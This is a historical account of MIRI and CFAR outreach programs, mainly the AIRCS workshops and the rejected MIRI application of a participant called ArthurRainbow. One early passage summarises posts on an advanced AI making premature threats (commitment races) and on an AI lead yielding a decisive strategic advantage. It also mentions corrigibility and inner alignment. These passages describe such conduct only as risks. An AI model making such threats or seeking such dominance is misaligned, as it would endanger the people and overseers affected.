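This took place on 22 August, two days before the end. Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, wrote in an *Announcement* that the purpose was to practice taking part in a forum as a way of doing research. Most participants weren't used to writing posts for the internet, and he wanted them to go through the whole process of writing, publishing and getting feedback, some of it in person.

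Readers of the site were less sure about the timing. LessWrong normally got five or six posts a day, and the first writing day had produced 28. One reader warned that each post would get much less attention than usual, and suggested telling the authors so that they wouldn't be discouraged. The reader also thought the comments might be worse, because regulars would keep jumping between posts and feel anxious about welcoming so many newcomers at once. Pace agreed that spreading the posts out would be better, but there wasn't enough time left in the program. He also thought a delay could make publishing harder for nervous authors, just as putting off a worrying email can make it harder to send. His solution was to publish roundups in the following weeks, each featuring three to five of the posts.

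Most authors eventually got a response. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts besides the announcement, and only two have no comments. Two of the 28 posts from 2018 also have none. The typical post has about five comments in the 2018 list and seven or eight in the 2019 list. These totals include comments from later years and authors' own replies, so some authors may still have received few comments in the first week.

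The posts received very uneven attention. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the two that readers scored highest, and MIRI picked both as highlights. *The Commitment Races Problem* describes a danger in bargaining. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to do this first, before thinking carefully or finding out what the other is doing, and if both do it, they crash. Kokotajlo worried that an advanced AI system might likewise see an advantage in committing itself early, and so make threats or demands before it understood enough to choose them wisely.

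In his other post, *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Kokotajlo argued that a group with a lead in AI could end up far enough ahead to dominate the others even if AI improved slowly, over years. If one system became vastly more capable within days, whoever controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else. Many people found slower improvement more reassuring because rivals would have time to keep up. Neither post needs the mathematics that Garrabrant's exercises taught.

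Others stayed closer to MIRI's own problems. John Wentworth, for example, connected markets with MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. Hubinger wrote again, this time about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

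## AI Risk for Computer Scientists, 2018 to 2020: format, teaching and scale

### CFAR for ML

Two months after the 2016 summer program, CFAR held another free workshop, this time for students and researchers in machine learning. CFAR advertised it as a four-day workshop on applied rationality with an extra day for discussing the long-term effects of AI. CFAR staff called it "CFAR for ML". MIRI did not help run it.

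The workshop began on 30 August in a Victorian mansion in Oakland. In *Bay Area II*, Aslanides recalled about 30 participants and ten staff. The participants came from Google Brain and university groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford, among other places. The workshop drew people with machine learning experience, whom Open Philanthropy had worried CFAR might not attract.

A grant from the Future of Life Institute almost certainly paid for CFAR for ML. In 2015 the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, describes one award, a recommended $111,757 for a 2016 workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, with whom Salamon was to keep in touch afterwards. The CFAR staff member who later mentioned a grant did not give the amount, but the recipient, year and audience match,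 and none of the other free programs that CFAR advertised for that summer was for AI students. If it was the same grant, the workshop fell well short of 45 people. The staff member put attendance at 23, even lower than Aslanides's estimate.

Aslanides skipped the rationality techniques but described some of the games. In one, called Calibration Market, players take turns giving a probability that some statement will turn out to be true. Players gain points for moving the probability toward the truth and lose points for moving it away. Suppose the last player said 50% and the next says 80%. The second player gains 68 points if the statement is true and loses 132 if it is false. If a player really believes the probability is a, says b, and follows someone who said c, the player's expected score is

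100 × [a log₂(b/c) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − b)/(1 − c))]

The expected gain is highest when b equals a, whatever the previous player said. In the example, a player who is 80% sure and says so can expect to gain about 28 points, but only about 8 if they claim to be 95% sure. The game therefore rewards people for knowing how sure they are and saying so.

Many of the statements were about the players, such as whether a randomly chosen participant would do something when asked, or about how the market would end. The proof does not quite work for these statements, because a bet on one can affect whether it comes true. Garrabrant wrote about the same difficulty on the 2018 writing day.

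The staff member described CFAR for ML as a "one-off experiment", a mostly standard CFAR workshop with a day on alignment added at the end, in reply to a past attendee who had assumed it was a prototype for AIRCS. AIRCS had a different team and smaller groups, and spent much more time on AI.

### Why MIRI wanted programmers

Until 2017, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. That year it began a second line of research alongside agent foundations, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The researchers would build software to test their intuitions about alignment, and MIRI thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could help.

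One of MIRI's aims was to replace gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, because often nobody can tell how the trained network works. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely useful but produced systems people could understand from the start. It did not expect to match ordinary machine learning on speed or cost, and warned that its programs would not be classifying pictures of cats anytime soon. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional programming language, in which programs are built largely from mathematical functions. This is one reason so many people at AIRCS were interested in Haskell.

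At the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) announced a goal of hiring around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its yearly budget to rise from about $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019 if it succeeded. It had already hired its first engineers, including Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, formerly lead architect at the software company Quixey. Blake Borgeson, co-founder of the biotechnology company Recursion Pharmaceuticals, was helping with recruitment, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

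MIRI came close to its goal. A year into the plan, it reported in its *2018 in review* (2019) that it had added three research staff and thought six to eight by the end of 2019 was most likely. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) announced that it had added eight, with a ninth due in February, for a total research team of 20. Its spending had grown much faster than planned, to around $6 million that year. Not all of the new staff were there to write software for the new research; Evan Hubinger, for example, was continuing his own work on inner alignment.

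MIRI had meanwhile made itself harder to join. In 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most new results would stay inside the organization unless someone made a case for releasing them. Soares, who wrote much of the announcement, was worried that research meant to make AI safer might also make it more powerful. He compared interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, with probability theory. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, while probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread ideas like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but that publishing ideas like probability theory might do harm, and he did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI's would be.

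He also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. Some had caught themselves avoiding ideas they might later regret sharing, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. In his view, few people outside MIRI had much use for half-finished ideas, which he compared to Michael Faraday's notebooks. Faraday discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could explain it only through hundreds of pages of notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

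Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. The first he listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. A programmer considering leaving a good job could not read the research they would be working on. MIRI suggested AIRCS as one way for such people to get to know its staff and culture. They could spend several days learning how MIRI's researchers thought, but would not necessarily learn what the job involved. One attendee, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic who had applied to MIRI, hoped to learn at the workshop why it wanted programmers, but he went home with no idea what he would have done there.

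### Four days in Bodega Bay

In September 2018, seven months after the first AIRCS workshop, MIRI described the series as invitation-only and aimed at possible hires with strong engineering backgrounds. The organizers later accepted mathematicians, physicists and others with technical skill. Both CFAR and Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who handled admissions, conceded that the name was not quite right. The former postdoc heard that a friend with a doctorate in economics had been invited too.

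The workshops took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Participants met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and traveled to the house together, a drive of about two hours. Most shared bedrooms. MIRI paid all expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world. The attendee counted four days and five nights, which probably explains why the organizers' figures for the workshops' length differ.

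CFAR's staff said that a typical workshop had about 15 participants and that they wanted small groups to leave more time for one-on-one conversation. The attendee remembered about 20 at his. Most of the workshop staff were current or former employees of MIRI or CFAR.

Sessions lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks between them and longer breaks for meals. For nearly every session, the organizers split participants into two, three or four groups and repeated the class for each one. This took a lot of the instructors' time, but a class might have only five or six people, few enough for a real discussion. The groups changed often, so everyone met everyone else. Now and then someone announced a two-minute clean-up, and people tidied whatever was near them.

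Evenings were for games, night hikes and conversation, with a party on the last night. There were also two sessions in which anyone could teach anything. At the attendee's workshop, these included a lecture on category theory and quantum circuits, and some programming in Haskell. He offered an introduction to Anki, a flashcard program, but nobody chose it.

He was surprised that the small talk was often far more technical than the classes. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer whom MIRI had hired in 2018, spent much of his time talking about the theory of programming languages. Kmett said he had been to eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to talk to other programmers about AI risk. He had a reputation in that community and did not want to give people the wrong idea of MIRI by being unprepared.

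### The half on rationality

CFAR (2019) described the curriculum as roughly half rationality and half material on the alignment problem. In the rationality half, instructors taught bucket errors, inner simulation, double crux and Focusing, which CFAR also taught at its other workshops. They also taught people to notice question substitution, in which someone unknowingly answers an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, someone who is asked how likely a technology is to arrive within twenty years may instead answer how easily they can imagine it.

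Participants practiced each technique on a problem of their own, either about AI or personal. The attendee did not know how to begin on an AI problem, so he used personal ones. The instructors usually ran out of time before helping everyone.

Participants also spent a lot of time circling, in small groups on the first two days and then all together, for much longer, on the third. The instructors told them that they would not really learn what circling was, because circles could vary as much as pieces of music. One attendee, a computer scientist, found this hard because he wanted to know whether he was doing the exercise correctly. As far as he could tell, its purposes included putting feelings into words and noticing one's own thinking as it happened. Another participant asked why they were circling when they had only four days and were supposed to be discussing AI. The first attendee had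 heard that CFAR did not usually include circling in its mainline workshops, where it worked less well.

Some of the rationality teaching was about AI risk. In one class, Salamon asked participants to list reasons thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner, and that some people would panic and be unable to do anything useful. CFAR's staff said that the later workshops had more of this teaching, or more on AI itself, than the early ones.

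The attendee left thinking that Salamon had given them a rule never to explain the dangers of AI to anyone who had not asked. Salamon and Shlegeris both said afterwards that he had misunderstood. Salamon usually followed such a rule herself, with exceptions, and told people so when they asked for advice, but neither she nor AIRCS required it of anyone. She thought it was healthier for people to take in a difficult subject at their own pace.

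### The half on alignment

The other half covered forecasting, what different researchers thought the technical problems were, and what might be done about them. It included Paul Christiano's proposal for building safe AI by iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into smaller ones and giving those to several copies of an AI system. Developers then train a new system to give the same answers on its own, and the person uses copies of it to answer still harder questions. The proposal's inclusion is some evidence that AIRCS, like the 2019 summer program, taught more than MIRI's own view.

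The participants knew very different amounts about AI risk. One was doing a doctorate related to AI safety, and another could say which researcher had argued what in which paper. Others were new to the subject and had come out of curiosity. The staff designed the classes for everyone, but newcomers sometimes found the conversations between classes hard to follow.

In one talk that was not directly about AI, the speaker described a failed attempt to simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons. The attendee remembered the speaker being glad that nobody had managed it, since a working simulation might bring dangerous AI closer. The speaker later denied ever having thought this, and said the research was, if anything, slightly good for safety, because learning to read a simple nervous system might help people interpret an AI system's decisions. The attendee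 accepted the correction and was a little alarmed at how much he had got wrong. His account of the classes is the most detailed one, and it may contain other errors.

### Computers, brains and evolution

Shlegeris also taught at the workshops, including a class on when AI might match human intelligence. In it, he compared the computing power of nature with that of machines. He calculated nature's by multiplying how often a neuron fires by the number of neurons in a brain and the number of living creatures on Earth, and the machines' by multiplying the number of computer processors by their speed and memory.

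The attendee's summary has no figures, but rough ones illustrate the comparison for a single brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each one fires ten times a second and signals 5,000 others each time, the brain handles about four quadrillion signals a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2019 could do nearly 150 quadrillion operations a second, or about 35 for every signal. If 35 operations are enough to imitate one signal's effect, the computer can match the brain's speed.

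The attendee recalled Shlegeris concluding that supercomputers should already be able to simulate a human being, that ordinary computers would be able to before long, and that future supercomputers should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life.

Evolution matters to the argument because it produced intelligent animals without anyone understanding how intelligence works, as MIRI pointed out in its 2018 announcement. Simulating a particular brain, by contrast, requires knowing how it is wired and how its parts work. If computers became powerful enough, people might be able to do what evolution did by trying enormous numbers of programs and keeping the best. MIRI did not find this reassuring, because a similar search for AI would run into the inner alignment problem. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans later invented birth control.

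The second half of the comparison is much weaker than the first, at least in the attendee's version. A computer that kept pace with every living creature would need as long as evolution took. Animals with nervous systems have existed for more than 500 million years, so the computer would have to run 50 million times faster to repeat their history in ten years. Shlegeris may well have dealt with this, since the attendee was summarizing a 70-minute class in one paragraph.

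Shlegeris pointed out that nobody had done anything close to these simulations, told the participants that everything he had said was just words, and asked them what was wrong with it. He often asked questions like this, which the attendee thought were an interesting way to find out how people reasoned, and very hard to answer.

He answered that one would have to simulate the world around the brains as well as the brains themselves, and the ways they affected one another. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary estimate, because a creature's survival depends on its surroundings, and simulating those could take more computing power than simulating the creature.

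He had a more basic objection that he kept to himself, partly because he was hoping for a job. He had taught introductory programming, and the class reminded him of students who asked why their program did not work when he could not see why they had expected it to. In his experience, programs work only when somebody has a plan and carries it out precisely, so nobody should be surprised that a simulation of evolution doesn't exist, even if the hardware for it does. Most programs also have mistakes at first, and if each attempt ties up a supercomputer for weeks, hardly anyone can get enough computing time to find and fix them.

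Evolution is the best reply to the first part of this, since it produced human intelligence without a plan. The second part is harder to answer, because a programmer copying evolution would still have to write the simulated world and the rules for who survives in it, and get both right within a reasonable number of attempts. So the estimate can help predict when computing power will stop being the obstacle, but it is little help in predicting how much work would be left.

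The attendee kept asking staff why they expected human-level AI so soon. One told him that it was probably fewer than ten breakthroughs away. He replied that fast progress did not guarantee arrival, just as a number can grow exponentially and never become infinite. Someone else said that even if AI research got stuck, people would reach human-level AI by simulating a brain. He thought that this too might need fundamental discoveries, and that companies would not pay for these if the rewards were decades away, while universities could no longer wait that long. He had just learned double crux, and by the end of the conversation he had found that they disagreed because he was far more pessimistic than the staff about the future of scientific research in general.

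### Common sense and extreme scenarios

MIRI and CFAR both described AIRCS as a way to find researchers. According to MIRI, the people it hired or tried out usually came from the workshops. CFAR wrote that the workshops were designed to recruit and train programmers for technical work on alignment, mainly for MIRI's benefit, and gave about a third of its staff time to them. Staff gave some participants broader reasons. They said it was good to meet people from many fields because a useful idea might come from one that nobody yet connected with AI safety. They also said that if researchers ever needed a lot of help quickly, they could turn to people who already knew the basic ideas.

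Salamon did not think recruitment was the main purpose. In December 2019 she joked that CFAR should be called the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". She used "singularity scenarios" to mean futures in which machines become far more intelligent than people and the world changes beyond recognition. She thought taking such futures seriously typically disoriented people more than losing their childhood religion.

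Most of her examples were about ordinary life. Someone goes to the beach with friends because they have read that rest prevents burnout, and finds that the friends seem to be making meaningless noises about nothing important. Others can no longer take an interest in their partner's problems, or wonder whether the usual moral rules still apply when the stakes are so high. Someone who has accepted one strange conclusion that their neighbors would reject may start to accept strange ideas of every kind. Salamon considered all of these mistakes, and said that most people who made them got over them.

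Salamon compared what CFAR could offer to meeting other atheists after losing one's faith, and seeing that they still get up in the morning and care about other people without believing that God is the reason to do so. At AIRCS, someone new to AI risk could meet people who had worried about it for years and still had friends and hobbies. Salamon also treated each workshop as a "sandbox", a small temporary culture where she could learn what helped people do research while remaining ordinary human beings. She hoped that MIRI and other lasting teams could use what she learned.

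One reader asked how CFAR helped people with these confusions and whether they still confused Salamon herself. Another had noticed that the confusions seemed rarer among people who worked full-time on AI risk. This reader suggested that such people might already have been through that stage, that those who coped badly might never have taken the jobs, or that it might help to see colleagues every day who took the same things seriously. If the last explanation is right, being around others at AIRCS may have mattered more than the classes. It would also be a reason to keep in touch with participants afterwards, since the workshop lasted only four days.

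The attendee wondered why, if CFAR's techniques helped people face something as frightening as AI risk, nobody was using them to help people think about global warming or poverty. CFAR still taught most of the techniques to the public at its mainline workshops, and Salamon said this helped keep the methods from fitting only people who worked on alignment.

The staff were sometimes reluctant to frighten people. When the attendee asked why there was no lecture on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, a MIRI researcher told him that they did not want to be the one to explain why everyone was going to die within a few decades. He understood the reluctance but felt that hearing such explanations was the point of attending.

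### Return visits and the number of workshops

Many people came more than once. Salamon said they would spend a few days thinking hard about AI risk, go back to their job or studies for some months while the ideas settled, and then return. There were also workshops for AIRCS alumni, which the attendee understood to be more technical. He did not expect an invitation because he felt he had contributed no new ideas at the first workshop. CFAR separately held alumni workshops on subjects unrelated to AI, such as double crux.

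MIRI reported eight AIRCS workshops for 2019 and planned ten for 2020. The number for 2018 is less certain. A member of CFAR's staff said the workshops had run about nine times a year since they began, which would mean eight or nine in the first year. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) gives a lower rate, about one every two months, or six a year. That figure was only meant to help applicants choose between the two programs, and MIRI's count for 2019 is more reliable.

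Sixteen or seventeen workshops with about 15 participants each would make roughly 250 places by the end of 2019. The number of people was smaller, because some attended more than once. AIRCS still probably reached more people in two years than the summer program did in five.

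## Admission, hiring and what AIRCS participants reported

### Getting a place

On its page about AIRCS, MIRI invited applications from anyone "technically adept" who would enjoy thinking about AI risk. It drew participants largely from communities whose styles of thinking it considered well suited to the subject, but named only functional programming. Functional programmers were also the easiest for MIRI to hire, because it wrote much of its code in Haskell.

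Edward Kmett was well known among them. When he joined in November 2018, MIRI (2018) credited him with popularizing lenses, a tool for working on one part of a larger structure. A Haskell program usually changes data by making a new version of it, so correcting the postcode of a company's head office means building a new address, a new office with that address and a new company with that office. A lens describes how to reach one part and rebuild whatever surrounds it. A programmer can combine lenses from company to office, office to address and address to postcode, then change the postcode in one step. Kmett also maintained a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers used alongside the core ones, including some for computer graphics and for the calculus behind deep learning.

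Kmett's name probably made a free retreat about AI risk look more respectable to Haskell programmers, though it is hard to tell how many came because of him. He used his many visits partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety and effective altruism worked with the computer scientists and mathematicians he usually spoke to.

People could apply through a short online form. The pandemic-era version, MIRI's *Apply*, had required questions about the applicant's background in AI safety, favorite topics in computer science, proudest work, and studies in mathematics or physics. Applicants also had to say whether they had come across the rationality community, for example through LessWrong, and how they had heard of the workshops, including the name of any friend who had told them. Links to GitHub and LinkedIn were optional. The form had no question about wanting a job. MIRI's staff then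 talked with applicants about their interests and availability. Buck Shlegeris, who handled admissions, spent about half his working time on recruitment and outreach of this kind.

### An application by way of Bodega Bay

Other people came to AIRCS because they had already applied for a job at MIRI. *AIRCS Workshop*, by the LessWrong user ArthurRainbow, is the fullest public account of that route and of any AIRCS workshop by a participant. ArthurRainbow, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic, wrote for future applicants what he would have liked to read before he went.

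Few other applicants have written about their experience. Viktoriya, a programmer who applied to MIRI in 2020 and did not attend AIRCS, later listed what a job seeker could learn online about working there. Her post, *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, includes only one applicant's story besides her own, evidently ArthurRainbow's. She had come across many negative impressions of MIRI but allowed that this might be due to self-selection, and she wished more people would share their stories.

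She was probably right about self-selection. AIRCS had offered roughly 250 places by the end of 2019, and participants who enjoyed the four days and then went back to work had little to write about publicly. Those MIRI hired had more to say, but they would have been writing about their employer. ArthurRainbow thought he would have held more back if he had got the internship.

ArthurRainbow had discovered MIRI through Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction and essays. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post in which Shlegeris urged every software engineer in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. ArthurRainbow applied, although he was a researcher who sometimes programmed and was only loosely attached to the movement.

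He began with an online quiz run by Triplebyte, a recruitment company, which he found extremely easy. Then he had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important. At best, he was convinced that its staff thought so, and because MIRI depended on donations, it had a strong incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. The best argument he could find for working on alignment was that MIRI's founders had believed in it before anyone knew there would be money in it, and when Yudkowsky could have earned a living in far easier ways. This is reasonable evidence that they were sincere, but as he pointed out, it doesn't show that they were right. He assumed he would be rejected for saying all this, but the interviewer didn't seem to mind.

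The second call was technical, and he described his answers as far from perfect. One question was about Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and he answered with the closest thing he knew from Haskell. Another question required him to design a data structure. He gave the correct worst-case running time but could not prove it, and realized after the call that the proof was very easy.

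MIRI then invited him to AIRCS and gave him a programming task to finish in 14 hours over two days. He had two options and turned down the one that looked more interesting because it would have taken him a week of reading. MIRI paid him for all of this time. He would not give the rate, but said that two hours' pay was more than a French doctoral student earns in a day, and that he had never heard of anyone paying job applicants. Shlegeris, the recruiter in his account, replied that paying for trial work was considered good practice, and that a software engineer in the Bay Area would have charged more.

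ArthurRainbow was puzzled that he was flown to California before the result of the task was known, since waiting would have been cheaper. Shlegeris explained that he had thought ArthurRainbow very likely to do well on the task, as he did. He was less sure that ArthurRainbow would suit MIRI, which the task could not settle. ArthurRainbow knew less about AI safety than many of the people Shlegeris considered for MIRI. Shlegeris's best guess before the workshop was that he would not be a good fit right away, and inviting him to AIRCS was a gamble that this guess was wrong.

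In the meantime, ArthurRainbow read criticism of MIRI, including the claim that it was a cult. He could see why people thought so, since MIRI asked for money to save the world. But the claim didn't frighten him much, because he had spent far more on Tolkien and Terry Pratchett than on Yudkowsky's book, and MIRI had just paid him the highest wage he had ever earned.

ArthurRainbow went to AIRCS a month later. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote to him that "we decided that we don't want to move forward with you right now". MIRI gave no detailed reasons, but he strongly suspected several. He had contributed less to discussions than other participants, because many talks were too general for him to say anything concrete about them. He was still not convinced that the risk was as high as the staff believed, and he had kept saying so. A MIRI staff member had told him that his questions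 showed he didn't really understand the risks. The recruiter had heard the same doubts on the first call, so ArthurRainbow was much less surprised by the refusal than by MIRI having considered him at all.

Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had been the deciding factor. He left it thinking that his guess was right and the gamble had failed, though he told ArthurRainbow, truthfully, that he hoped they would keep in touch. He also called ArthurRainbow a really smart person and a good programmer.

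ArthurRainbow got a quick answer, but another applicant, Viktoriya, was left waiting. She took the same kind of quiz in March 2020, and a week later Triplebyte congratulated her on doing particularly well. The same day, Shlegeris rejected her but sent a list of tasks she could do to get back into the process, each of which looked like about a week's work. She was living in Russia and needed a visa, and she did one of the tasks in time she could have spent on other American applications. Two months later Shlegeris replied that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed, but nobody contacted her. She came to suspect that MIRI no longer needed programmers and was using the pandemic as an excuse, since it had hired at least three other people in the meantime.

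A former MIRI employee who had handled some of this correspondence gave a more mundane explanation. MIRI tracked applicants, but as far as he knew nobody checked whether any were being overlooked. Applicants whom the staff were unsure how to judge often waited a long time for a reply or never got one. He thought Shlegeris had been better at this than he was, and that a rejection that left a way to be reconsidered was kinder than silence. That would depend on someone replying to the people who asked to be reconsidered.

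### A workshop and a job interview at once

ArthurRainbow's main complaint was that he was being assessed during exercises that called for candor. As he understood circling, the instructors wanted him to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who might soon discuss whether to hire him. CFAR's techniques raised the same difficulty, because he had to practice them on a personal problem. One of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary, and the instructor helping him think about it might also have a say in whether he got one. The workshop was part of his job interview, and he filled in a feedback form about it on the last day, before he knew the result.

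He believed the staff were there to meet people and teach, not to spy on him, and that nobody was taking notes. When he first raised the problem, someone from MIRI advised him to see the workshop as a place to socialize and perhaps make contacts, and to forget about the interview. But MIRI did base its decision on the workshop, so the advice would have been hard to follow even for someone who cared less about the result. He spent much of the four days wondering how to talk about his problems when doing so might keep him from getting the job.

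ArthurRainbow raised this with Shlegeris during a trip to the beach. Shlegeris agreed that exercises such as circling could be a problem for applicants but didn't think he could do anything about it. ArthurRainbow suggested that MIRI either warn applicants that parts of the workshop would be awkward for them or give them an answer before they came. He added at once that he wasn't asking for an answer himself, which was untrue. He was fairly sure by then that the answer was no, and hearing it would have been a relief, but he was afraid that asking would lower his chances.

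On the last night, by the fire, he heard the staff say that they loved recruiting because it let them work with extremely interesting people, and that such people were hard to find. He could not explain exactly why this bothered him so much. Shlegeris didn't quite understand the complaint either. A reader suggested that the remark might have sounded as if anyone MIRI turned down was not interesting, which was surely not what the staff meant.

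Shlegeris replied to the whole account soon after it appeared, and showed ArthurRainbow the reply before posting it. He disputed several descriptions of what people had said, and thought "being asked to be as honest as possible" was a bad description of circling. He thought he did warn applicants about the awkwardness and was unusually open with them. ArthurRainbow granted that he might have forgotten a warning or not taken it seriously enough. But he did not recall anyone mentioning the guess that he knew too little about AI safety, and he would have liked to know. He thought an ordinary company would obviously want an applicant with the right background, but MIRI was unusual enough that he could imagine it wanting programmers who got on with its staff and could learn the rest on the job.

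This seems to be the more serious communication failure. Even with a warning about awkwardness, he would not have known what MIRI was looking for. If he had known that MIRI doubted his background, he could have spent the month before the workshop reading about alignment, or treated the trip as a holiday with a small chance of a job. But telling people that they will probably fail may deter the unlikely candidates Shlegeris wanted to invite.

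Anna Salamon answered that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that the organizers hoped participants would go on to various careers in AI safety. ArthurRainbow was surprised that she pointed this out, since he thought he had made it clear. He had no objection to the other purposes, but the mixture troubled him because exercises that might suit a retreat were also, for him and a few others, part of an interview. Salamon said she did not know whether the organizers would find a better format. She said they kept getting feedback and making small adjustments, but that progress was slow.

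Ben Pace of LessWrong defended the method. He thought it was better to look for people with unusual ways of thinking than to hire whoever already agreed with MIRI, and that a workshop gave both sides more time than a two-hour interview to find out whether they could work together. He cited Kmett, who he believed mostly did his own work and helped MIRI where their interests overlapped. Kmett said this was roughly right. He looked for obstacles to remove around the edges of MIRI's research, partly because some of his projects needed outside feedback and could not be done in secret. He had enjoyed the arrangement, and Soares had let him choose much of what he did.

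Kmett had also enjoyed talking to ArthurRainbow, who had just the knowledge of logic Kmett needed at the time, and was sorry that the application had failed. But an applicant could take little comfort from the comparison with Kmett, because he was already famous in his field when he joined, and MIRI could judge his value without first finding out how well he understood AI risk.

Pace also wrote that ArthurRainbow had probably suffered more from the situation than most people. He thought the typical person at such events had a strongly positive experience and managed to ignore the question of jobs. But he had felt the same strain at many Bay Area social gatherings where potential employers were present, and did not know what to do about it. His impression of the typical participant carries some weight because he knew the community well, but he gave no figures.

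### Judgments of the teaching

ArthurRainbow had arrived with four goals: to find out what people could actually do to advance AI safety, to understand why they thought the danger was so great, to get an internship, and to see California and meet the rationalists he had read about. He considered the last mostly a success, the second "kind of a success", and the other two complete failures.

He was delighted by the food. Many people there were vegan, and every meal offered a wide choice of good vegan dishes. He was puzzled, though, that people so careful about what they ate used disposable plates. He also praised the technical conversation, especially Kmett's talk about Haskell, which was unrelated to AI.

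Circling impressed him less. Putting feelings into words and examining his own thinking reminded him of blogging, because whenever he failed to write something, he wrote about why. He concluded that either circling was not new to him or he had missed the point and done something familiar instead.

In December 2019, a CFAR staff member defended circling after a regular at CFAR's events asked whether the organization was drifting away from science. The staff member wrote that many promising people around CFAR were bad at imagining what the person they were talking to was feeling. In the staff member's view, this mattered for research because early hunches, such as a sense that one line of inquiry is more exciting than another, often come before anyone can put them into words. If so, researchers who could pick up on each other's hunches would have an advantage. CFAR had gone to specialists in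 this skill, as it might have gone to any other field for something it lacked.

The regular found this helpful but not sufficient. CFAR and its alumni explored many practices that outsiders usually take as a sign of lost interest in evidence. He did not object, and had found one of the practices valuable himself. But he thought that unless CFAR eventually wrote down what it had learned in a form others could check, outsiders could not tell whether any of it was true, and insiders might not be able to either. ArthurRainbow's doubt about whether he had done the circling correctly was a small example of that difficulty.

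The failure of his first goal reflects worse on the workshop, since AIRCS was supposed to be about AI risk. After all the classes, he still did not know what concrete work anyone could do on alignment. When he asked, a staff member suggested he read the online forums where researchers discussed open problems and write down any ideas he had. He thought this might be fun, but he needed to earn a living first, and if MIRI didn't think he could help full-time, he didn't see how he could help in his spare time.

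One commenter, who had left a workshop with "a similar amount of confusion", told him that he was not to blame, that he had understood the arguments about risk rather well, and that it was MIRI's loss not to have hired him. The commenter had attended CFAR for ML in 2016, not AIRCS, though CFAR's staff granted that the commenter might have felt much the same at a recent AIRCS. The comment is therefore evidence about how CFAR teaches AI risk, and only indirectly about AIRCS.

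*Bodega Bay workshop*, a much lighter account, may be about AIRCS. It does not name the program, but the place, the double crux classes and the AI sessions would all fit. The author liked the carpet, the legless adjustable chairs and the hot tub, once it had enough water. The author found a class on being curious about what goes on in other people's heads fascinating and hard to explain without sounding obvious. The author spent the next day annoyed with everything and did not want to be curious about the annoyance. When the classes turned to AI, the author stopped going and enjoyed skipping class in a beautiful place.

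These are the impressions of three people, only one of whom certainly attended AIRCS. The feedback forms would give a much better picture, but neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have published the answers or any average rating. ArthurRainbow gave the organizers most of his criticisms on his own feedback form. He also said he appreciated the workshop and hoped his account would come across as positive overall.

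### Fear and confusion

The staff expected some participants to find AI risk upsetting. ArthurRainbow thought they really cared about this and wanted to be sure that everyone could cope. Salamon taught a class on reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. During it, ArthurRainbow mentioned a theory that participants were not allowed to discuss and that, if true, would make thinking about AI risk a very bad idea. As he had expected, Salamon did not write the theory on the whiteboard.

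He thought being cautious about discussing AI risk with people who had not asked was like not showing slaughterhouse pictures to people who had not chosen to look. Even if the pictures would help animals, springing them on someone unprepared would be cruel. But he saw a difficulty with letting people decide when they were ready, because someone who has never had an anxiety attack or an existential crisis doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Salamon did not claim to have a general answer. When people asked her questions, she tried to have a real conversation with them without worrying too much about which way it would move their opinions.

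Salamon's list of common confusions, posted in December 2019, suggests what the staff were watching for. Besides the troubles with friends, money and ordinary morality, she had seen people hesitate to take AI risk seriously in case they would then "have to" change jobs or move across the country. Others got lost in questions about what a superintelligent machine should do with the universe. They wondered whether they were allowed to want themselves and their friends to stay alive, or whether the future was meaningless because they could not picture what they would do with so much of it. Some became so absorbed in the idea that the world might be a simulation that they grew confused about everyday events. Salamon wrote that none of these confusions affected most people, but that she had seen each of them, or something close to it, several times.

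One reader thought that leading people into this kind of crisis was acceptable, and even a normal part of growing up, as long as someone also showed them the way out. By that standard, it was fine to introduce people to AI risk among others who had been through the same crisis, but wrong to persuade a clever stranger to worry and then leave them to cope alone. AIRCS met the standard better than a lecture or an article would, but least well for people who came once, found that they could not help, and went home.

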